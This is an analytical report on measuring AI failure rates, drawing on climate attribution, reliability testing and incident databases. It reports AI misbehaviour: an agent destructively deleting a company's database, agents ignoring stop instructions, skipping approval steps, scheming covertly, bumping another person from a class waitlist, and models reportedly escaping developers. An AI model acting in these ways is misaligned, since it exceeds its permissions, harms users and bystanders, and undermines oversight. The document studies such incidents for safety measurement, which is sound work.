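A GEV curve fitted to the years up to 2020 described those years very well. It also put the ceiling at 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C, even in today's warmer climate. The event was more than 4°C above that. By the usual method p1 and p0 were both zero and their ratio was undefined, although the heatwave had plainly happened. The researchers tried three ways of treating the new observation:

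| Treatment of 2021 | How rare the event is in today's climate |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | Impossible |
| Leave it out, but reject any curve that makes it impossible | At most once in 10,000 years |
| Include it | About once in 1,000 years (95% confidence: rarer than once in 100) |

The second treatment fitted the earlier years noticeably worse. The third included the event that prompted the study, which the group normally leaves out because including it exaggerates the trend. The researchers thought this was less of a problem here because they had chosen the exact area for its population and terrain. They said none of the three was fully satisfying, and used the third.

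From the observations alone, the probability ratio was 390, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 to infinity. For each of the 21 climate models that had passed their tests, the researchers then took the temperature that the model reached once in 1,000 years, rather than 39.7°C, and estimated how much rarer it would have been without human influence. These temperatures varied from 30°C to 43°C. Combining the observations and models, the researchers concluded that climate change had made the heatwave at least 150 times more likely and about 2°C hotter, with a range of 1.2 to 2.8°C.

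Some of these conclusions are more secure than others. The estimate of how rare the event is today depends heavily on how one treats a single data point. The claim that it would have been virtually impossible without climate change is more secure, and Philip and colleagues say that it doesn't depend strongly on the exact return period. The change in intensity has the narrowest range, and it also helps in interpreting the probability ratio. A heatwave 2°C cooler would still have beaten the old record by 3.7°C, so unusual weather contributed a great deal to the extreme heat.

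The forecast-based study gives a smaller ratio of at least 8, with a range of 2 to 50. Both studies find that climate change made the heatwave more likely, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Forecasting systems start from observed weather, so the forecast-based study may address a narrower question, which could explain part of the gap.

Other researchers doubt that the heatwave was as statistically unpredictable as it first seemed. Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* describes a method that better accounts for how far each extreme event spreads, and reports that this method could have anticipated 96% of the temperatures recorded. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* uses a distribution with a heavier tail for Portland and gets a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. That range includes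 the 700 years that Philip and colleagues obtained for Portland when they included 2021, so the dispute is mainly about whether the earlier data should have made such heat look impossible.

A more basic uncertainty is whether the old record was relevant at all. The heatwave may have been very bad luck. Philip and colleagues estimate that about 60 areas of similar size fit on the world's land, so a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave should strike one of them roughly every 15 years. Alternatively, some process such as drying soil may have amplified the heat in a way not seen in earlier years. The event would then belong to a different population of heatwaves with different and possibly unknown statistics. *Preliminary analysis concludes Pacific Northwest heat wave was a 1,000-year event…hopefully* gives the example that such an event might happen once in 50 years. The researchers assumed bad luck and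 recommended further work on the alternative.

After decades of data, one extraordinary event made climate scientists worry that the underlying population of events had changed, whereas with AI models such a change could happen at every release. A new version may well resemble the old one, but an analyst who combines their records without checking is assuming that it does.

### Storylines

*Anthropogenic contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave* sets the probability question aside. It argues that the temperatures were too far above the fitted ceilings for a confident statistical claim, and instead uses two regional climate models to simulate the heatwave itself.

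This resembles what Shepherd (2016), in *A Common Framework for Approaches to Extreme Event Attribution*, calls the storyline approach. It examines how known factors altered one event, without estimating how probable the event was. Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of Extreme Climate Events*, suggest treating the weather pattern as given and largely unaffected by climate change, then asking how the extra heat and moisture changed its effects. One of their examples is the flooding around Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. They argue that unusually warm seas influenced the floods and that human activity contributed to the warmth.

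The approach is most appealing when an event depends on an unusual wind pattern. Such patterns vary so much naturally that any effect of warming on them is hard to detect, so a study of probabilities may find no effect even if warming made the event worse. Scientists know much more about how warming affects moisture in the air.

The two approaches fit together in one equation. Let C be the weather pattern and E the extreme event, and suppose for simplicity that E happens only under C. Then

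p1 / p0 = [P1(C) / P0(C)] × [P1(E given C) / P0(E given C)]

A storyline study takes the weather pattern as given and examines how warming changed the event, often by estimating how much more severe it became. A probability study must also account for how warming changed the frequency of the pattern. If warming doubles the chance of a flood under a certain pattern but halves how often the pattern occurs, the probability ratio is 1. A storyline study would correctly find that warming made this flood worse, but a town would be wrong to conclude from it that floods will be more frequent.

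Philip and colleagues object in their protocol that storylines are not meant to show how the frequency of similar events is changing. They add that a single event is hard to define robustly, because no climate model can reproduce it exactly and it will never happen again. Storylines also require expert judgement, so they are difficult to produce routinely.

Lloyd and Oreskes had already argued in *Climate Change Attribution* (2018) that the two approaches answer different questions. They hold that neither is right or wrong in itself, and that the choice should depend on what people need to know about the case. This seems a fair answer to the complaint that storylines don't give a frequency, since they were never meant to. Philip and colleagues largely accept this answer. They prefer probabilities because planners need them, but they consider storylines very relevant for understanding where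 an event came from.

A more technical objection is that the weather that produced a record was probably close to ideal for producing one. If researchers hold most of those conditions fixed and change one, almost any change will make the event less likely, even one that has no such effect in general. Philip and colleagues recommend simulating a warmer climate as well as a cooler one. If the event weakens in both, the weakening is probably a result of starting from ideal conditions.

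An investigator could construct a storyline for the PocketOS deletion without any base rate. They would take the credential mismatch as given and examine what difference the agent's broad access made, or the lack of a confirmation step in Railway's interface. The effect of adding a confirmation step is fairly easy to work out, but it is harder to work out how a particular change in training would have affected the agent's decision to guess, because there is no equivalent of the physics that links warmer seas to heavier rain. The objection about ideal conditions also applies here. If a failure needed an unlikely series of circumstances, changing almost any of them would have prevented it, so the investigator could mistake whichever one they happened to change for the main cause.

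## How much evidence can gather before a model version is replaced?

When the Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026, the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.6, was 78 days old. Anthropic had released its successor, Opus 4.7, eight days earlier. Anyone estimating a failure rate for Opus 4.6 had less than three months of use to draw on.

The table shows how quickly Anthropic has replaced its Opus models. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and apply to the company's own platforms. Most of the release dates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The release dates of Opus 5 and 5.5 are calculated from their earliest retirement dates, which Anthropic sets one year after release for newer models.

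| Version | Released | Newest Opus for | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 days | 15 June 2026 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 111 days | 5 August 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 days | 22 January 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 days | 5 February 2027 or later |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 days | 16 April 2027 or later |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 57 days | 28 May 2027 or later |
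| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 60 days | 24 July 2027 or later |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | still newest in early December | 22 September 2027 or later |

A version was typically the newest Opus for about ten weeks but remained available for a year or slightly longer. Versions therefore overlap in service. On 1 June 2026, customers could choose among six Opus versions, so one could infer little about any single version from a count of all Opus runs that day.

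The leading model changes even faster as developers compete. On Epoch AI's capability score, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, for a median of about seven weeks each. But a model loses the lead as soon as any rival scores higher, even by less than the margin of error, and its customers may keep using it for months. Time in the lead therefore measures how fast the frontier moves, while the evidence about a version depends on how long it is in service and how much people use it.

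Time in service also varies between products. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four months later. Developers who pay to use the model in their own software can keep using it until 1 April 2027, according to OpenAI's retirement schedule. The company promises at least six months' notice for most models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Previews of agents can be especially short-lived. Google set a shutdown date of 5 October 2026 for an agent preview labelled May 2026.

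Retirement can also prevent outsiders from collecting more evidence about a model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving model weights, and it still offers the retired Claude Opus 3 to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. But it hasn't promised to keep every retired model available.

### Changes under the same name

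A model name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Google's "gemini-pro-latest", for example, is an alias for whichever version Google chooses. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated* (Jessie, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog, gives 6 March 2026 as the date the alias would switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Software that requested the alias before and after that date would have used two different models, but its logs might record only the alias.

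A model's deployment configuration can also change while its name stays the same. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a version of its programming interface that no longer accepts "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A developer can also rewrite a model's standing instructions, tighten a safeguard or route some requests to another model. If such a change affects the failure in question, evidence may have much less time to accumulate than the version spends in service.

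### No failures in n uses

Suppose that a version has run n times without a particular failure. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt, because the failure may just be rare. Let p be the probability of failure in each use, and assume that p is constant and the uses are independent. Then

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

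n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10 million therefore takes about 30 million clean uses. A chat product with 100 million uses a day reaches that number in about seven hours. A specialised agent that runs 1,000 times a day needs about 82 years. Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus for six weeks. In that time, the agent would run 42,000 times, and a clean record would only show that the failure rate was below about 1 in 14,000, which is roughly 700 times the rate we wanted to rule out.

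A good model may also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10 million, it will average three failures in 30 million uses and has only a 5% chance of none. To have an 80% chance of no failures, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 134 million. A single failure raises the number of uses needed for the test to about 47 million.

The rule also assumes that someone would notice every failure. If people notice only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n, and the agent would need about 164 years. Some failures are easier to miss than others. PocketOS could hardly miss the loss of its database, but a company might never notice an agent adding a hidden recipient to its emails.

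Runs are often less independent than they seem. Suppose that all 42,000 runs took place at 20 companies, that the failure depends mainly on how a company sets up its systems, and that a dangerous setup will almost certainly produce the failure within six weeks. The clean record then amounts to 20 independent tests, and as many as 14% of similar companies could still have a dangerous setup. More runs at the same 20 companies would hardly reduce that figure.

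### Has the new version become worse?

Many failures are common enough that a customer expects some and mainly wants to know whether the latest version has more. Suppose the old version is known to average 10 failures over a certain amount of use. A new version that fails twice as often would average 20. The customer could decide in advance to treat 16 or more failures as evidence of an increase. A version with the old failure rate would produce that many about 5% of the time, and a version with double the rate would do so about 84% of the time.

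With half as much use, the test becomes much weaker. The customer would expect five failures at the old rate. To keep false alarms below 5%, the customer would have to wait for ten before raising an alarm. A version that fails twice as often would reach ten only about 54% of the time.

Usually the old rate is itself an estimate from a limited record, so chance affects both counts. Suppose that both versions get the same amount of use and the new one fails r times as often. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the old version must have produced about

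½ × [2.49 / (√r − 1)]²

failures. The number 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, which corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.842, which corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a count varies by roughly the same amount whether the count is large or small. For a doubled rate, r = 2, it gives about 18 old failures and 36 new ones. If the old rate is already known, ¼ replaces ½ and the answer is about 9, or nearer 10 once the calculation allows for counts being whole numbers.

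| Increase in failure rate | Failures expected at the old rate, if that rate is known | Failures needed if both rates are estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31 | 61 old and 92 new |
| Double | about 10 | 18 old and 36 new |
| Triple | 3 | 6 old and 17 new |

An agent that runs 1,000 times a day would have to fail about once in 2,300 runs to produce 18 failures in six weeks. If failures are rarer, comparing two consecutive six-week versions has less than an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate, and below about 1 failure in 5,000 runs that chance drops under 50%. For instance, if the old version failed once in 20,000 runs and the new one twice as often, they would average about two and four failures. Collecting 18 failures from the old version would take nearly a year, and the new version would have to be observed for just as long.

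Frequent replacement also means frequent testing. Anthropic replaced its newest Opus seven times in the 16 months covered by the table. If a customer tested for an increase in failures each time and the failure rate had never changed, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold would lower that chance, but the customer would need even more failures to detect a real increase.

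### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers encountered these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

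This calculation assumes that the chance of failure for each input stays constant. They note that if it varied, even more testing would be necessary. They also examined software that changes as programmers repair it after each failure. Researchers had tried to predict the repaired program's reliability from the record of its earlier versions, using reliability growth models.

One program in their data failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. A curve fitted to these results implies that each repair removes about three quarters of the remaining failure rate. If that pattern continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Butler and Finelli quote the software researcher Littlewood, who similarly concluded that even if a program did become that reliable,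 nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

Growth models need some regularity in how the software changes. In this example, each repair corrects a known fault in the same program, and the failure rate has to keep falling at a steady pace. Retraining an AI model may fix one fault and introduce others, so a run of improving versions is weaker evidence that the next will be better.

AI developers have some advantages over aircraft engineers. A failure rate of 1 in 10 million runs is a much easier target than the aircraft standard, and a huge number of copies of a popular model already run at once. Testing can also be faster than real use. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a system that receives one input a month, each taking only a tenth of a second to test, could meet the aircraft standard after about 16 days of testing. A developer could give a specialised agent simulated tasks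 much faster than customers give it real ones. But the developer would need 30 million realistic tasks and a way of judging each result, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The simulation would also have to include whatever causes the failure, such as the credential mismatch at PocketOS.

Road tests of self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates that demonstrating their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Even under aggressive assumptions, the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. The rule of three explains the lower end of the mileage estimate. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a self-driving car needs 300 million miles without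 one to show that it is at least as safe. Automotive Fleet quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. If those miles were free of fatal crashes, the upper bound on the car's fatal crash rate would still be 30 times the human rate.

Adding up miles this way also assumes that all the cars have the same risk. If the manufacturer updates the software after 150 million miles, neither version has the required 300 million on its own.

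One response is to count something more common than the serious failure, as with fevers after influenza vaccination. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo journeys with benchmarks for human drivers. That distance is far too short to draw conclusions about deaths, but less serious crashes happen much more often. Similarly, coding agents probably issue many unrequested commands for each one that destroys a database. Counting those commands would reveal a change sooner if they become more frequent when the serious failure does. A new safeguard that blocks only the most destructive commands would break that connection.

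Another response is to consider what people already knew before the car or agent went into use. Starting with no information, so that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, gives a simple result. After n uses without a failure, the probability that the next m uses will also be free of failures is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. Six weeks without a failure would therefore justify only about even odds on another six weeks without one, even if the version stayed the same.

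However, developers always know something about a car or an AI agent before they release it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list about system safety, makes this point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It suggests asking instead how much test driving adds to engineers' prior confidence, and mentions later work that allows for changes to the car or its use. This approach can reduce the testing needed, but strong claims remain hard to prove and the answer depends heavily on the initial confidence. For AI models, much of that confidence would have to come from earlier versions or pre-release tests, so the developer needs to know how well each predicts behaviour in use.

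### Common failures and rare ones

Turnover matters much more for some failures than for others. The table shows how long it takes to rule out a given failure rate if no failures occur.

| Failure rate to rule out | 1,000 uses a day | 100,000 uses a day | 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300 days | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 82 years | 300 days | 7 hours |

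For common failures in a popular chat product, replacing the model every few weeks hardly matters. A developer that measures misbehaviour in its own traffic, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT, can collect enough conversations from a new version almost at once. The developer is limited instead by how accurately it can recognise a failure. Suppose an automatic classifier wrongly flags 1 conversation in 10,000 and the real failure occurs in 1 in 10 million. Among 30 million conversations there would be about 3,000 false alarms and three real failures, so someone would have to read thousands of conversations to find the real ones.

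An outside researcher can't use the developer's traffic in this way. With a budget for 10,000 test runs, the researcher could at best conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300. More time before the next release would help only if it came with more money or access to the logs.

Turnover has its clearest effect where the table gives 300 days, for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs of a specialised agent. A version that stayed in heavy use for a year would produce enough evidence about this failure, but one that most customers abandoned after six weeks would not. A customer might reasonably worry about a failure this rare if the agent can delete a database.

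If gathering enough evidence would take 82 years, the main obstacle is the small number of runs, and a year without updates wouldn't remove it. Turnover still makes the problem much worse, because the operator can't simply add one year's record to the next. Ten years of clean runs on an unchanged agent would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1.2 million, compared with 1 in 14,000 after six weeks.

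## What is an AI failure rate a rate of?

The calculations about clean runs and doubled failure rates assumed that someone knows how many times people used a model. Outsiders seldom do. They usually have only a number of reported incidents, such as the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. A number like this combines three quantities:

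reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The table uses invented figures to show how a yearly total can double.

| | Uses | Harms per use | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 200 |
| A more harmful system | 1 million | 1 in 500 | 10% | 200 |
| More reporting | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
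| Much more use of a safer system | 4 million | 1 in 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

In the last row the system has become half as harmful per use, but anyone who sees only the reports will think it has become worse.

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes the missing denominator as the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. It gives four possible explanations for a doubling in the number of recorded failures: systems fail more often, people report more of the failures, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. A regulator would respond differently to each, but can't tell them apart from the count alone.

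### Choosing the denominator

Even with full access to the records, someone would have to decide what counts as a use. Santoro's hardest example is health care, where he describes three possible definitions. A use could be any output the AI system generates, including risk scores that no clinician looks at. It could be any decision in which the system made a recommendation and a clinician responded. Under the broadest definition, it could be any patient encounter in which an AI system was active.

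Suppose a hospital has 10 harmful outcomes in a month with 1,000 encounters, 4,000 AI-assisted decisions and 200,000 outputs. The failure rate is 1 in 100 per encounter, 1 in 400 per decision or 1 in 20,000 per output. If the hospital then doubles the number of outputs by having the system update its risk scores twice as often, and there are still 10 harmful outcomes, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

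Santoro adds that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. He also notes that even a perfectly measured rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision wouldn't show whether the AI caused them. To judge that, a hospital would also need the background rate from unassisted care.

Coding agents pose the same difficulty. Suppose an agent takes a destructive action once in every 100,000 actions. If a typical run has 20 actions, about 1 run in 5,000 will include a destructive one. If customers start assigning longer tasks and a typical run grows to 500 actions, that rises to about 1 run in 200. The agent would look 25 times as dangerous per run, even though its failure rate per action had not changed. Both rates are correct, but a customer who wants to know how likely a job is to go wrong needs the rate per run, while a developer who wants to know whether the model has changed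 is better served by the rate per action.

Sometimes people know how many organizations use a system but not how much they use it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But the relevant denominator is the number of hiring decisions that AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose.

Three studies have tried to interpret incident counts despite these problems. They start from the same premise, which is unsurprising because Simon Mylius co-authored all three and Santoro advised a related project. They differ in how much information they have about exposure.

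### Conversations about self-harm

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate exposure from scattered public figures. They ask analysts to begin with a question in a fixed form: among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in a given period? Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They want to know how many of these conversations each year involve the chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them.

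Incident databases were nearly useless for this. In the AI Incident Database, the researchers' automated search found two matching harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all the increase came from two entries that each described large numbers of people or chatbots, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. In the OECD's collection, the researchers found one harm in 2024 and four in 2025 after removing such entries and duplicates.

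They therefore built an estimate from other sources:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. Using its share of web traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States, the researchers estimated that American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million to 243 million a week.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every chatbot.
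3. OpenAI had also published figures on how often its models gave undesired replies in such conversations. The researchers applied these to every chatbot too.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Undesired replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

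The number of bad conversations rose by two thirds while the rate per conversation fell by nearly half. (The paper prints the last calculation upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Dividing the rounded figures the right way round gives 1.7/3 ≈ 0.57.)

The 33% average for 2025 combines periods with very different failure rates. Mengesha and colleagues assume that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired reply in about 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The first drop coincides with the release of GPT-5 in August, and the second with an October update to GPT-5 that kept the same name. If use grew steadily over the year, roughly four fifths of the year's undesired replies came before August, mostly from a model that was no longer the default by the autumn. Someone investigating a death in March would therefore need the 60% rate, even though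 8% would be the relevant rate for deciding in December whether the current model was safe.

The researchers classify the overall trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but harm per use isn't. To allow for error, they assume that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. These factors are rough judgements. Their simulation gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". Improvement therefore gets about six times as much weight as deterioration, but almost a third of the weight goes to neither.

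The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of chatbot users by the same proportion in both years, the error would cancel out of the rate. The fall from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures for undesired replies and on the assumption that those figures apply elsewhere.

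That assumption is the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so the researchers were extrapolating to a growing part of the market. Google, whose Gemini was the second most popular chatbot, had published no comparable data by May 2026. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps such as Character.AI that are designed to be agreeable. If these apps didn't improve when ChatGPT did, the average rate of undesired replies could fall without helping the users most at risk. OpenAI's figures also come from "challenging" conversations, so applying them to all relevant conversations probably overstates the number of undesired replies.

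Even so, the exercise is more useful than the raw counts because it makes each assumption visible, and a reader who rejects one can change it and recalculate. But it can't always be done. Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams and couldn't classify either, partly because attackers don't announce their failed attempts.

### Miles and collisions in California

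Santoro calls autonomous vehicles the one domain where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these records to find out how much they could have learned from news reports alone.

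One study used 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025. Mileage data covered four of those years, from December 2020 to November 2024. In that period, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents per month stayed flat, but the number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. That is a drop of about 1.1 over the four years, which would be a large improvement if it were real.

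The apparent fall in incidents per mile may be due to chance, which would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time if there were no trend. The raw number of incidents showed no significant trend either, rising by 0.006 incidents a month from 2014 to 2025 (p = 0.775), although a statistical model designed for counts did find a significant rise of about 44% every three years. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in deployment, rather than increasing risk, explains the number of incidents. A safer reading is that these data show no sign of cars becoming more dangerous per mile, but don't establish that they became safer.

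The numerator also includes events that could not have happened during the miles in the denominator, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a useful rate. The miles were all driven in California, but some of the 75 incidents happened elsewhere. The incidents also include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a case in which the navigation app Waze was involved in a wildfire, and autonomous miles are the wrong measure of exposure for both.

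The official collision reports do match the miles, so Abraham and colleagues compared them with the news-based incidents. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it to 0.20 at most, which was still not significant.

They then assigned each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the news-based incidents and once using the official collisions. The two assignments agreed in 15.3% of the 85 months compared, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

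κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

The news-based data had no incidents in 46 of the months, while companies reported at least one collision every month, so the two sources had to disagree in those months. In the other 39 months, they still agreed only about a third of the time.

News reports can even move in the opposite direction from collisions. In October 2023 the driverless taxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the news-based series rose because journalists were writing about Cruise. That increase wasn't statistically significant by itself, but an analyst without the official data would have had no reason to suspect that collisions had fallen.

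Abraham and colleagues think that a panel of experts could do better than a formula. An expert can read the incident reports, notice when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise left, and infer how exposure changed. But to judge risk this way, they assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. This may be reasonable for a closely supervised taxi fleet, but it would be a poor assumption for a new AI model, because people are usually trying to find out whether the new version is more dangerous.

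### Incidents posted on X

There is no equivalent of the mileage reports for misbehaving AI agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered their 698 incidents from posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction to stop.

The researchers began by collecting posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word connected with scheming or an expression of alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. They kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

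| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, though the test used only 52 posts. Most of the incidents scored near the threshold, with 516 of the 698 at exactly 5 and only one at 8. A slightly stricter threshold would have removed nearly three quarters of them.

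The number of incidents grew 4.9 times, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, which chance can't plausibly explain. To check whether people were just posting more about AI, the researchers compared this growth with that of posts that passed the first screening, which grew 1.7 times, and negative posts about AI in general, which grew 1.3 times. The proportion of screened posts with credible evidence rose from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

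This comparison addresses explanations such as more people joining X or complaints about AI becoming fashionable, which should have increased both kinds of post by about the same factor. It may even correct too much. A striking incident prompts other people to write about scheming, so the incidents could have caused some of the growth in discussion.

The comparison can't rule out that people were using agents more. Someone who switches from asking a chatbot questions to letting an agent edit files gives it many more chances to ignore an instruction, but doesn't necessarily post more about AI. Suppose the number of agent runs tripled in those five months, and users became 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot when an agent misbehaved. There would be 4.8 times as many reported incidents with no change in the failure rate. These two numbers are invented, but nobody outside the AI companies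 can show they are wrong.

The comparison also doesn't hold the models constant. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several releases during the study, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the agent framework OpenClaw in November, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and GPT-5.4 in March. The incidents in the first and last months therefore came from largely different systems. Even if the failure rate did rise, the new models may have misbehaved more, new software may have given them more freedom, or users may have moved from carefully built products to carelessly built ones.

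The researchers acknowledge most of this. They say the increase could reflect a greater propensity to scheme, wider use of agents or changes in reporting, and that their method can't separate these explanations. They can show that certain behaviour occurs outside laboratories at all, because a single authentic transcript is enough for that.

### The rise in July 2026

Their project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June.

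June seems to have been a quiet month. The Observatory had recorded 1,664 incidents in 2026 by late August, an average of more than 200 a month, so some of July's near-doubling comes from a low starting point. July's total was also slightly lower than the 319 incidents the original study found between 9 February and 12 March. Yet news coverage presented July as exceptional. The Observatory may therefore have changed its counting rules after the original study, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

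AI incidents also received unusual publicity in July. On 16 July the software platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers both this and a similar disclosure about Anthropic's models. By 6 August, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) had described several separate incidents that came to light within a few weeks. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, which relays a Guardian report, also presents the Observatory's figures in this context.

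The Observatory records an incident only if a user notices it, recognises it as significant and posts about it, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Publicity probably affects all three steps, much as it seems to have affected reports about RotaShield. A developer who has just read about agents breaking out of a test environment might post a screenshot of an agent skipping an approval step, which they would normally ignore.

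The dates of the posts would help test this explanation. If publicity caused the rise, posts should have jumped in the second half of July, and more of them should describe events from earlier months. If a particular product caused it, the rise should be concentrated among that product's users and should have begun when the product was released or updated. Monthly totals can't distinguish these patterns. Both causes may have contributed, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

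The OECD's monitor, which collects news reports automatically, then listed the Observatory's figures as an incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). An analyst counting entries would add one event for the whole of July, while one counting the harms described in each entry would add more than 300, some of which the monitor might already contain.

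### Different deployments of the same model

Even if a developer solved all these problems and published the exact number of runs and failures for one model version, the reference class problem would remain, because the runs may have little in common except the model. In one incident in the Observatory's collection, an Australian gym member's agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. That agent and the one at PocketOS had different tools, permissions and tasks. Even if they had used the same model, the number of gym bookings that went smoothly would be almost useless for estimating the chance of losing a database.

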